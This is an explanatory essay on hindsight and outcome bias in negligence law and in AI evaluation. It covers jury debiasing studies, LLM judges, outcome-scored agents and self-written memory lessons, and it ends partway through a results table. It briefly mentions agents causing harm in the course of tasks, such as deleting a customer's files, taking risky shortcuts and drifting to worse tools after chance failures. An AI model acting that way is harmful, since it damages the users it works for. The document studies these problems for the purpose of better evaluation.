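In 1988, Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and asked them how probable each of three diagnoses was. Those who had been told the correct diagnosis rated it more probable than those who had not. Peters reports that this difference was no longer significant among participants who had to list one piece of evidence for each diagnosis before giving their estimates.

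This probably works by breaking up the causal story that leads to the known outcome. To write down evidence for another diagnosis, people have to go back to the case history and find facts missing from that story. If a judge merely tells them to imagine other outcomes, they can agree, think of nothing in particular, and conclude that there were no other outcomes, as the drawbridge jurors may have done.

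Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers tried a similar exercise on members of a jury pool in Phoenix, who rated the work of auditors whose client had gone bankrupt. The average rating was 4.91 among people who did not know the outcome and 2.97 among those who knew of the bankruptcy. Another group knew of the bankruptcy but also estimated the probability of other outcomes in which the company stayed solvent, and added an outcome of their own. Their average rating was 4.21, so the exercise removed about 64% of the effect.

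The number of alternatives seems to matter, but researchers disagree about how. Michelle Nario and Nyla Branscombe found that explaining one alternative eliminated the bias, and that explaining several made estimates lower than those of people who did not know the outcome. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that having to think of many alternatives increased the bias, apparently because people who struggle to find them decide that the real outcome was bound to happen. A court using this method would do best to ask for one or two alternatives.

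*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests, less encouragingly, that the method may work because people faced with competing possibilities split the difference, or choose a middle answer because they feel less certain. That would lower an exaggerated estimate of 80%, but it would not help a juror who puts a 1% risk at 4%, because a middle answer would be even higher. Most accidents are unlikely beforehand, so a technique that works for three plausible diagnoses may not work for judging the risk of a warehouse fire.

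Courts would also find the exercise awkward. Conklin doubts that a lawyer could set jurors a written task, and Rachlinski considered such methods too intrusive for a courtroom. Wittlin has drafted a milder instruction for jurors to imagine specific alternatives, including any that the defendant proposes, and suggests that writing them down might help. She also recommends that judges sitting without a jury write down one or two alternatives. In her view, people can do this and still treat the outcome as evidence. A juror who considers how often careful owners have fires is estimating the part of the likelihood ratio that people tend to neglect.

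The best evidence on judges gives this advice only partial support. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1997) tested two methods on 157 state judges. Without either method, judges who knew of a bad outcome rated the auditor's work lower than judges who knew of no outcome. One method roughly eliminated the difference. Considering alternative outcomes has worked best with other people, but according to Conklin it made no difference to these judges, so the successful method was presumably the other one.

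### What a defence lawyer can do

Existing rules already allow a lawyer to tell jurors that the accident looks more predictable now than it did at the time. *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments* (Stallard and Worthington, 1998) tested whether this helps, using three videotaped versions of the closing arguments in a commercial case. In the version meant to reduce the bias, the defence lawyer told jurors that the other side wanted them to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks", an American term for people who criticise a football team's decisions the day after the game. She ended by asking them not to second-guess the defendants.

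The participants were 147 college students. Of those who did not know the outcome, 29% considered the board's decision negligent. Of those who knew it, 57% considered the decision negligent after the ordinary arguments and 37% after the lawyer's appeal. The appeal therefore removed about 70% of the effect of knowing the outcome. If the three groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this 20-point reduction runs from about 1 to 39 points.

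Stallard and Worthington think the appeal succeeded because it gave jurors another story to draw on. If so, it resembles the side-by-side endings that worked in Kneer and Skoczeń's flood experiment. But the city's lawyer in the drawbridge experiment made a similar appeal without detectable benefit.

Trial consultants have found similar tactics useful. A 2013 article in The Jury Expert reports that significantly fewer mock jurors found negligence when defence lawyers told a story with a plausible alternative ending, pointed out which information had emerged only later, repeatedly directed attention to the time before the accident, and warned jurors against second-guessing. Because the lawyers used these tactics together, we can't tell which ones mattered.

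Any benefit would also depend on the lawyer's skill, and a skilful lawyer can use the same argument for a client who was careless. A claimant's lawyer can answer it by pointing to warnings that the defendant had at the time. That exchange would help jurors more than a general dispute about hindsight, because it focuses on what the defendant knew.

### Experts on hindsight bias

Some defendants have asked psychologists or other experts to explain hindsight bias to the jury, but American courts have mostly refused to allow it. In *Hill v. Emergency Medicine of Idaho* (2025), a man had gone to an emergency room with mild symptoms, been sent home, and returned with a massive stroke. One of the defence's medical experts warned the jury about judging the case in hindsight. Idaho's supreme court held that this testimony was unnecessary and irrelevant, because the average juror already knows that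 "hindsight is 20/20".

Rost collects similar rulings in *I'm Not an Eye Doctor, But I'm Here to Help You*. In 2021, a federal judge in New York noted that neither the court nor the prosecution could find any federal court that had admitted expert testimony on a jury's hindsight bias. In 2023, a California federal court held that a drug company could argue about hindsight bias without an expert. In 2012, a Colorado judge was concerned that the research did not identify which circumstances produce the greatest risk of bias.

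Rost objects that knowing the proverb is different from understanding the bias. He is right, since the proverb means that things look clearer afterwards, not that people overestimate how clear they looked before. But the courts may have reached a sensible result for a poor reason, because understanding the bias does little to prevent it. An expert who only describes the bias gives jurors much the same help as the plain warning, at greater expense. The Colorado judge's objection is stronger, because an expert can't say how much the bias has affected a particular jury.

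Expert testimony about hindsight bias may be more useful for criticising another expert's opinion. The New York ruling noted that such testimony was admissible for this purpose in that case. If a claimant's physician formed her opinion after reading about the patient's death, the jury has good reason to learn how knowing about the death could have influenced her.

### Separate hearings on liability and damages

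People can't be biased by a fact they never learn. In a bifurcated trial, jurors first hear about the defendant's conduct and decide liability. They hear about the full extent of the injuries only if they find the defendant liable. Rule 42(b) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order separate trials to avoid prejudice, among other reasons.

Several studies found that separated trials help defendants. Alison Smith and Edith Greene found in 2005 that mock jurors judged conduct less negligent when they heard no evidence about the injuries. In an experiment by Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens, 85.4% of verdicts on general causation favoured the claimants in single trials, compared with 68.6% in separated ones. But claimants who did win after a separated trial received larger awards.

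Real trials show the same pattern. Wittlin cites a 1963 study by Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan of a federal court in Illinois that permitted separate hearings. Defendants won about a third of the single trials that reached a verdict and over half of the split ones. This is rare evidence from actual juries, but the court did not split cases at random, and judges may have split those in which the defendant had a better chance of winning.

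Groebe's version of the drawbridge case also included a group of mock jurors who heard only the evidence on liability. According to The Jury Expert, 54% of them held the city liable, compared with 41% of jurors judging in foresight and 95% of those who learned the full damage. Groebe concluded that bifurcation had eliminated hindsight bias because the difference between 54% and 41% was not statistically significant, but a 13-point difference could still be real. Groebe found no clear difference in estimates of risk, so bifurcation may have reduced the jurors' wish to blame the city without changing their view of the danger.

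Even in a split trial, jurors know that somebody was hurt. The claimant may testify from a wheelchair, and jurors who hear nothing about an injury can imagine one. In Groebe's other experiment, jurors found more liability after imagining a severe flood than a typical one, which suggests that what they imagine affects their judgment. Splitting the trial therefore hides the severity of the harm better than the fact that harm occurred. It also takes time, since some witnesses may have to testify twice, and it can't help in a patent case where the jury has to see the invention.

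Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed a version in which jurors don't learn which choice the defendant made. In their example, a food-processing plant could treat its waste with a chemical that would reduce the risk of bacterial infection but increase the risk of cancer. Jurors would hear about both risks and decide what a reasonable operator would have done, without knowing whether the person suing had an infection or cancer. This hides the outcome almost completely, but only when either choice could have led to a lawsuit. For example, jurors asked whether a warehouse owner should have inspected his wiring will guess that he didn't.

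### Keeping particular facts from the jury

Even when a judge can't hide the injury, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers unfair prejudice, may allow the judge to exclude a photograph, a later discovery or the size of the loss. Judge Flaum based his objection in *Sherrod v. Berry* on the same rule. Wittlin, drawing on work by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, recommends that judges compare the chance of a wrong verdict if they admit the fact with the chance if they exclude it.

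Suppose that, without the disputed fact, an unbiased juror would put the probability of negligence at 40%. If the fact is five times as likely when the defendant was careless as when the defendant was careful, it should raise that probability to about 77%. Excluding it would produce the wrong verdict, so the judge should admit it. If the fact is only 1.25 times as likely, it should raise the probability to about 45%, and the defendant should still win. But a juror who treats it as twice as strong as it is would reach about 63% and find for the claimant, so the judge should exclude it. When the other evidence strongly favors one side, the decision matters less, because neither the fact nor the bias is likely to change the verdict.

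Judges rarely have such figures, so they must guess. Some rules remove the need to guess by excluding a whole category of evidence. Rule 407, for example, generally prevents a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. A new handrail makes the old staircase look obviously dangerous, and Rachlinski considered excluding such evidence one of the more promising protections against hindsight bias.

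These procedures don't protect a judge who decides the case alone, because she has to see the evidence to decide whether to admit it. Several federal appeals courts have held that judges should not exclude evidence as unfairly prejudicial in a trial without a jury. Wistrich and colleagues found that information could influence judges even after they had ruled it inadmissible.

### Experts who don't know how the case ended

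Courts could also withhold the outcome from the experts who testify about what careful conduct required. In a blinded review, a physician would receive the patient's records only up to the disputed decision and write down whether the care was adequate. She would then learn the outcome and give a separate opinion on whether better care would have prevented it. If she then changed her first opinion, she would have to explain why.

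The support for blinded review is indirect but strong. In the Dutch experiment, physicians who were told no outcome approved of the care in the abdominal pain case far more often than those who were told of a bad one, and a blinded reviewer would be in much the same position as the first group. But a physician who receives a file from a lawyer will suspect that the patient did badly. Mixing in files of patients who did well would make this harder to guess, but it would cost more. A claimant's lawyer could also commission several blinded reviews and disclose only the critical one, unless the court appointed the reviewer or required both sides to disclose every opinion.

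### Which procedures have the best support?

The table ranks the procedures by the strength of the evidence that they reduce the effect of a bad outcome, from strongest to weakest.

| Procedure | Evidence | Who took part | Main obstacle in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hearings | Several experiments and a comparison of real trials | Mock jurors and real juries | Jurors still know that harm occurred |
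| Writing down or estimating other outcomes | Several successful experiments, but apparently no effect on judges | Neuropsychologists, a jury pool, judges | Jurors would have to do a written exercise |
| Blinded expert review | Experiments comparing reviewers with and without the outcome | Physicians | Reviewers may guess the outcome |
| Defence lawyer's argument | One small success and supportive mock trials, but no benefit in the drawbridge case | Mostly students and mock jurors | Depends on the lawyer |
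| Fuller or earlier instructions | A few successes, none of them repeated | Mock jurors, students, online volunteers | Judges seldom give them |
| Plain warning | Mostly failures | Various | Few, but little benefit |

This ranking omits exclusion under Rule 403 because its effect depends on which fact the judge excludes. Expert testimony about the bias should rank the same as the plain warning unless someone shows that it works better.

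Conklin and Weber tested their instructions only on individuals reading cases of half a page or less. People also judged cases alone in the written exercises of Arkes and of Lowe and Reckers, and in the comparison of physicians. These experiments don't show whether the benefit would last through a week of testimony and jury deliberation. Deliberation might strengthen it if one juror reminds the others of the instruction, or erase it if most of them already think the accident was bound to happen.

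A more lenient judgment is not always more accurate. *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes* reports that people overreact to a bad outcome when the evidence makes negligence fairly unlikely, but underreact when it makes negligence likely. If the evidence justifies a 90% probability that an auditor was negligent and a juror says 75%, a procedure that reduces the influence of the outcome could move her estimate further from 90%. Most experiments on remedies can't detect this because they measure only whether people become more favourable to the defendant. Researchers would need to give participants cases with both careful and careless defendants, and check whether a procedure clears more of the careful ones without also clearing more of the careless ones.

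## Do language models used as judges show the same biases?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the work or conduct of others. It is given a case file and some criteria, and returns a score or verdict, usually with reasons. Developers use LLM judges to grade other AI systems, including the steps an AI agent took, and an insurer could use one to sort malpractice claims. Language models learn from text by people who often knew how the events they described had ended, so the models may have picked up hindsight bias and outcome bias too.

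Bias in an LLM judge could do more damage than the same bias in a person, because one model can decide thousands of cases with the same error. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims, and doubling the estimated risk would change the finding from careful treatment to negligence in 400 of them. A model that doubles every risk would get all 400 wrong. Human reviewers differ in how strongly outcomes sway them, so they would get some of the 400 right, and a doctor could ask for a different reviewer. Asking the same model again would give much the same result, and averaging several of its answers would reduce random variation but leave the bias.

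### Early evidence from models now superseded

In 2024, Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility, using language models in place of people. According to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), the models showed much larger effects than people had. But an effect measured in standard deviations can be larger without a larger change in the answers, because it also grows when answers vary less, and a model may answer the same question almost identically each time. A gap of half a point on a seven-point scale is 0.5 standard deviations if answers typically vary by one point, but 2.5 if they vary by only 0.2. Newer models have also replaced the ones available in 2024.

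*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. Each problem had two versions, identical except for the detail meant to trigger the bias, and the problems were set in 200 management decisions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, five Llama models, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, two Gemma 2 models, Mistral Small and Large, two WizardLM-2 models, Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5 72B and Yi-Large. Newer models have superseded all of them.

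All 20 models showed some hindsight bias. The average score was 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect. Under the formula that Malberg and colleagues used for most of the biases they tested, a rise from 40% to 60% would give that score. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest score (0.53), while Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same company and generation, had one of the lowest (0.17). Llama 3.2 1B scored only 0.12, but it failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests, so its low score may not reflect good judgment. The 30 biases tested did not include outcome bias, and none of the problems was a legal case.

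### Forecasts and reconstructions in newer models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last at both low and high reasoning effort. It also tested two older models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B.

The hindsight experiment used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A description of this kind might involve a bicycle left out in the rain, which could rust or disappear. Every question went to a new session with no memory of the others. In one version, the model forecast how likely an outcome was. In another, it was told that the outcome had happened and asked to reconstruct the earlier prediction. A third version added an instruction to set the outcome aside and judge "from the situation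 alone". In a fourth, the model was told the outcome and then asked the original forecasting question.

The table shows how far each model's reconstructions were from its forecasts, in percentage points, averaged over both outcomes. The figures without the instruction combine two differences that Jhang reports separately.

| Model | Reconstruction, told to set the outcome aside | Reconstruction, no such instruction | Forecasting question after learning the outcome |
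|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | +9.0 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94% |

When the models were told to set the outcome aside, their averages showed no ordinary hindsight bias, and five of the six were below the forecasts. Fischhoff's students, given a similar instruction, still put the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. The models may have overcorrected, since the instruction could also be taken to mean that the answer should be lower. Conklin's prompt to mock jurors may have worked the same way.

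Without the instruction, three models' answers shifted by 46 to 50 points, over four times the average shift in Fischhoff's first experiment. With shifts that large, the models seem to have been answering whether the event happened rather than misjudging how likely it had been. The last column of the table fits this explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability of 100% to every outcome it had just learned of, which is correct if the question is about what happened. Sonnet 5.5 and Flash at high effort gave only about 75%, apparently because they were still answering how likely the outcome had been. Those two also shifted least in the reconstructions.

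So the models may differ more in how they interpret the question than in how much knowing the outcome influences them. An insurer using GPT-6.1 Sol with a vaguely worded prompt would get inflated risk estimates in both cases, but if the cause is a misreading, clearer wording would correct most of the error. Jhang's preregistered tests of the instruction covered only Sonnet 5.5 and Flash at high effort, and confirmed that leaving it out raised their estimates. The much larger differences for the other models are descriptive.

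Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates of each probability and averaged them. This is a little like asking a juror to consider alternative outcomes, although all five estimates concern the same outcome. Averaging did not make the models more resistant to hindsight in general. Even when told to set the outcome aside, gpt-oss-120b rated outcomes 6.2 points more probable than it had forecast, the clearest sign of ordinary hindsight bias in the experiment. For Sonnet 5.5, Flash at high effort and Qwen3-8B, the average gap between hindsight estimates and forecasts moved closer to zero, because their single estimates had been too low.

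### Why familiar test items are hard to interpret

Jhang took the 90 items from COPA, a set of reasoning problems published in 2011. The models may have seen these problems and their answers during training. A forecast that relies partly on a memorized answer is a poor baseline for measuring hindsight bias.

Suppose a model would put an outcome at 60% if it had no memory of the item, but a trace of the published answer raises its forecast to 75%. If it then learns of the outcome and says 70%, the experiment records a drop of 5 points, although the estimate is 10 points higher than it would have been without the memory or the outcome. The error could go the opposite way for the other outcome of the pair, so the average could be too high or too low. Jhang lists familiarity, the wording of the question and random variation in the forecasts as possible reasons for the negative averages, and does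 not choose between them.

New items would remove this problem, and Jhang wrote some for other experiments in the same study. To test a model as a judge of negligence, the new items would also have to cover rarer events. An average shift of two or three points on everyday events is weak evidence of whether a model would judge a 1% risk to be 4%, as the juror did in the warehouse case.

### Ignoring the outcome or never seeing it

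Medical records present a more realistic version of the problem, because a complete file contains both the decision and what happened to the patient. Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues studied this in *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (2026). Jhang and Nakayashiki both report that models shifted their judgments in ways consistent with hindsight bias when they saw complete clinical timelines.

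Such a shift is sometimes justified. In Roese and Vohs's example of the missed tumour, a model could rightly use the later X-ray to decide whether the patient was already ill, but not to decide whether the doctor should have known. Asking a model both questions could show whether it uses later facts only where they are relevant.

A user who wants to keep the outcome out of a judgment can delete it from the file or tell the model to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that these two approaches had very different effects, though it studied race and gender rather than outcomes. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, both now superseded, 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions of the scenarios stated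 the person's race and gender, and others left them out.

Experiments on people usually show a bias only as a difference between groups, because someone who has learned a fact can't unlearn it. A model can answer the same question in a new session without the fact, so Christian and Mazor could measure, for each case, how far the model's answer was from the one it gave without the information. The table shows the average size of this difference in log odds, regardless of direction.

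| What the model was told | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Judge only a rewritten version without them | 7.25 | 3.81 |

A distance of 3.85 means that the odds of a "yes" typically changed by a factor of about 47, although a model that is nearly certain can change its odds by that much and still give the same answer. The instructions reduced the models' average tendency to favour particular groups, but most did not remove it. Every instruction also increased the distance between the models' individual answers and those they would have given without the information.

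The same could be true of Jhang's results, since large errors in opposite directions can produce an average shift close to zero. If a model judges one doctor's treatment too harshly, it doesn't help that doctor that the model judges another's too leniently. To show that an instruction works, a researcher would have to report the typical size of the error in individual cases as well as the average shift.

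Removing race and gender from the scenario worked better. Christian and Mazor showed each model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had given to this edited version. The models mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions were then closer to those made without the information than they were with no intervention, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models did not reliably remove the biasing information themselves. When Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 a tool for consulting a fresh copy and told it to ignore race and gender, it used the tool in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns. A model may also reject the blinded copy's answer. In disputes between two people, GPT-4.1 accepted that answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it favoured the other side. It is safer for whoever runs the judge to remove the information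 and use the blinded answer directly.

For a negligence claim, a model could assess whether the defendant took reasonable care in one session, using only the file up to the disputed decision, and assess causation in another, using the whole file. This could hide more from the model when it assesses care than separate hearings do in court, because in each session the model has only what the user supplies and what it learned in training.

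That exception rules out cases such as Wirecard. A model asked to review how regulators handled the company will probably know that it collapsed, even if nothing in the file mentions it. Jhang cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found limits to how well models can simulate ignorance of events from before the end of their training. Blinding would work better for an obscure claim, if someone also removed the complaint letter and any notes written after the injury. Blinding would also remove outcomes that are fair evidence, such as the absence of a gun in *Sherrod v. Berry*. A reviewer could compare the blinded and unblinded answers and ask what fact in the outcome justifies any difference.

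### Should a judge share lay intuitions about negligence?

Removing a bias from a model assumes that it should judge better than an ordinary juror. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes using models instead to show courts what ordinary people consider reasonable, which judges often have to guess. In a case about a television advertisement that jokingly offered a fighter jet for Pepsi points, the judge had no evidence of how viewers had understood the offer but ruled that no reasonable person would have taken it seriously.

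Arbel repeated three published studies of lay judgment with language models in place of the human participants, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In each session, a model saw one randomly assigned version of a case. It had no memory of other sessions, so it could not adjust its answers to make them look consistent across versions. When assessing negligence, the models gave more weight to what other people do than to costs and benefits, as the human participants had. Textbooks give priority to costs and benefits, in the form of the Hand formula.

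Whether that is desirable depends on what the judge is used for. A claimant deciding whether to settle wants to know what a real jury would do, including any bias. A full mock trial can cost about $50,000, so a cheaper simulation would be useful to people who can't afford one. But if jurors blame a defendant more after an accident, a simulated jury that didn't would mislead the claimant.

When a court or an insurer uses a model to decide whether someone was careless, matching lay intuition is a fault wherever that intuition is mistaken. A model that perfectly reproduced people's answers in the drawbridge experiment would also reproduce the gap between their foresight and hindsight judgments. That gap does not match people's considered view, since most of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants rated negligence equally when they saw both endings.

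The weight that models give to common practice is harder to classify. It could protect defendants from hindsight, because a judge who considers what other warehouse owners did has less need to estimate the chance of a fire. But it would also excuse a whole trade that had neglected a cheap precaution, which the court refused to do in *The T.J. Hooper*. A model that follows lay opinion on common practice may be less biased by the outcome and still reach the wrong legal result.

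Arbel also found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. Their numerical ratings exaggerated some effects and understated others. The much larger hindsight effects that Almeida and colleagues found would be an example of exaggeration. A simulated jury could then correctly show that an accident makes a negligence finding more likely, but badly misestimate how much more likely. Arbel proposes that judges consult such models as a reference, like a dictionary, and not use them as the final decision-maker.

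### Experiments that current models still need

None of these studies gave the newest models the same negligence case with and without an accident. Jhang's experiment is the most recent, but it measured only probability estimates, and changes in human jurors' risk estimates have not reliably predicted their verdicts. A direct test would repeat the drawbridge design with newly written cases, since the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the original. Besides the foresight and hindsight groups, it would include a third group in which models judge the same conduct with no outcome mentioned, to separate the effect of the accident from the effect of being asked to assign blame.

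Outcome bias should be tested separately, with stated odds like those in Baron and Hershey's gambles. A model that calculates well might keep its risk estimate at the stated odds and still rate the decision lower after a loss. Jhang's results can't show whether this happens, because they include no ratings of decisions.

Researchers also need to repeat the comparison between telling a model to ignore information and removing it from the file, using outcomes instead of race and gender, and including both careful and careless defendants. They need many different cases, because a thousand sessions with one model and one story precisely measure how that model treats that story, but are much weaker evidence of how the next claim will be decided than judgments from a thousand jurors.

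## What goes wrong when an AI agent is scored by its result?

Many scores for AI agents come from a program that checks the end result and records success or failure. This is called outcome-based evaluation, and it is simpler than using an LLM judge, which reads a file before giving a verdict. Outcome-based evaluation ignores the trajectory, which is the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (commands to outside programs, such as a database search), the results of those calls and the final reply.

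Coding agents are a typical case of scoring by result. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems), gives an agent a description of a software problem and the code as it stood before the repair. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the agent never sees the tests and passes only if all of them succeed after its change.

Developers also train agents on results. In one common method, an agent attempts the same problem several times, and the credit for each attempt depends on whether its final answer is right. Training then makes everything the agent did in a successful attempt more likely and everything it did in a failed one less likely. As *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out, this can encourage a useful tool call in one attempt and discourage the same call in another where the agent made a mistake several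 steps later.

### Sound choices that fail and unsound ones that succeed

Suppose sound choices succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 60%, and nine of an agent's choices in ten are sound. In 1,000 runs with one choice each, the results would be:

| Choice | Runs | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Unsound | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Of the 130 failures, 90 (about 69%) came from sound choices. A developer who treated every failure as a bad decision would misjudge those 90, and would also miss 60 of the 100 unsound choices because they happened to work.

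A failure is still evidence that the choice was unsound. By Bayes' rule, it raises that probability from 10% to 31%, which is a good reason to read the trajectory but not enough to condemn the choice. As agents improve, a failure becomes less likely to come from an unsound choice. If 99% of the choices were sound, sound choices would account for 96% of the failures.

### What more runs can correct

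Someone testing an agent can usually run it again, whereas a court can't rerun the year to see how often the same wiring would cause a fire. If the developer tried each choice 20 times and called it unsound when it failed at least five times, she would misjudge about 4% of the sound choices and about 5% of the unsound ones. If she judged each choice by a single run, she would misjudge 10% of the sound choices and 60% of the unsound ones.

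Luck of this kind is noise, a random error that shrinks as results are averaged over more runs. The average over many runs is a fair measure of how often an agent can be expected to succeed at whatever the check measures. Bias is an error in a consistent direction, and adding more runs does not remove it.

Results vary a lot from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark, for a total of 60,000 attempts at tasks. The highest and lowest scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points may be luck. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

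An agent's score on a single task varies more between runs than its overall score. *SaaS-Bench*, which tests agents on business software, reports that the same model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent ran five times on 32 scenarios, and 16 of them switched between pass and fail, yet the overall score barely moved (a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale). In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents' results on a single task typically varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points, but their ranking hardly changed between rounds.

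*Divergent Paths* (2026) comes closest to separating luck from conduct. It kept the record of what a medical agent had asked and learned, and had the agent make its final diagnosis again ten times. For the three main agents, between 17% and 34% of the records produced both right and wrong diagnoses. If those investigations were each scored by one final answer, the same work could pass or fail by chance.

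Averaging works better for comparing agents than for judging one decision. Like a court, a company whose agent has just deleted a customer's files has one bad result and must decide whether the agent should have acted differently. But the company may be able to restore the situation before the deletion and run the agent again to see how often the same choice leads to the same harm.

### Harm too rare to appear in a test

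Suppose a shortcut saves an agent $1 per run but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10,000. The expected loss is $10 per run, so under the Hand formula the agent should not take the shortcut. In a test of 100 runs, though, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that no disaster happens and the shortcut looks like a pure saving.

If at least one disaster happens during a test, the evaluator puts the risk at 1% or more, which is at least ten times too high. The average estimate over all possible tests would be correct, but most evaluators run only one test, and most of them would see no disaster. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

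A short test usually makes the shortcut's risk look too low, but hindsight tends to make courts overestimate it, because they hear about the shortcut only after the disaster and don't see the 999 uneventful runs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a million runs a day, the shortcut would cause about 1,000 disasters daily. Researchers are working on ways to find such failures with fewer runs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) stop partway through the model's answers and spend more of the remaining budget on those that seem to be heading towards the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the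 failure is more common and then corrects the estimate for this. Both methods require someone to specify the harmful event first, so they don't help with a disaster nobody thought of.

### Credit for the wrong steps

Outcome-based training has a bias that more attempts would not remove. Suppose an agent attempts a problem four times. Two attempts succeed, each with two turns and one tool call, and two fail, each with four turns and three tool calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* analyses a version of the method in which credit sums to zero over all the turns, so each turn in a successful attempt gets about +1.41 and each turn in a failed one about −0.71. If the tool calls are equally long, the two in the successful attempts get +2.8 in total and the six in the failed attempts −4.2. Training then discourages tool calls overall, even if every one of them worked.

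This happens whenever failed runs contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones. Agents tend to retry after a tool returns an error, and retries are more common in runs that end badly, so training penalises the attempt to recover along with the error. During training, the researchers saw accuracy rise and then fall below that of a model without tools, while the share of tool calls that worked shrank. Their correction, which includes a rule that total credit for tool calls can't be negative, raised average accuracy by 4.6 and 3.6 percentage points in two small models.

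*TRIAGE* (2026) also describes the converse error, in which training rewards useless or harmful steps because the run succeeded. Most of the improvement from its method came from detecting steps that set the agent back in successful runs, which a developer who examined only failures would never look at.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Some agents learn from results without retraining. After a run, the model writes a short lesson, which it reads in later runs. In October 2026, Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck in one run affects the next decision through such a lesson.

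The preregistered experiment used 256 synthetic "worlds", each a routine job such as exporting data or sending invoices. Two tools could do the job at the same cost. A log showed that one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In one world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it should not affect the choice.

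In the scripted previous run, an agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and the run either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. One of 11 models then wrote a lesson about the run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, then named the tool it would use next. The note was the lesson, a lesson written as if the run had ended the other way, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool.

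After the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs if they had read a lesson written from that failure. They did so in only 0.4% of runs if they had read either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. In every case, they had the same log and knew about the failure, so the lesson added no information about the tools. In the sample world, choosing the worse tool 11.6% of the time would lower the expected success rate from 84% to about 81%.

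The lesson had an effect only when combined with the reported failure. When models read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. A chance success by the worse tool also had almost no effect. Models chose that tool again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

The difference may arise because ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. The one for failures tells the model to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed", which implies that something was wrong with the run. Reviewers at a hospital that investigates only deaths may likewise assume that something was wrong with the care. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation, and the scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

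The models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, with either the lesson or the irrelevant note. The lesson's effects on Claude Haiku 5.5 (about 5 percentage points) and GPT-6 Luna (about 3) were small and too uncertain to count as detected under the study's rules. The table shows how often the other six models chose the worse tool after a chance failure, including when two remedies were tried.

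| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson with a reminder to judge the decision | Lesson from a single neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
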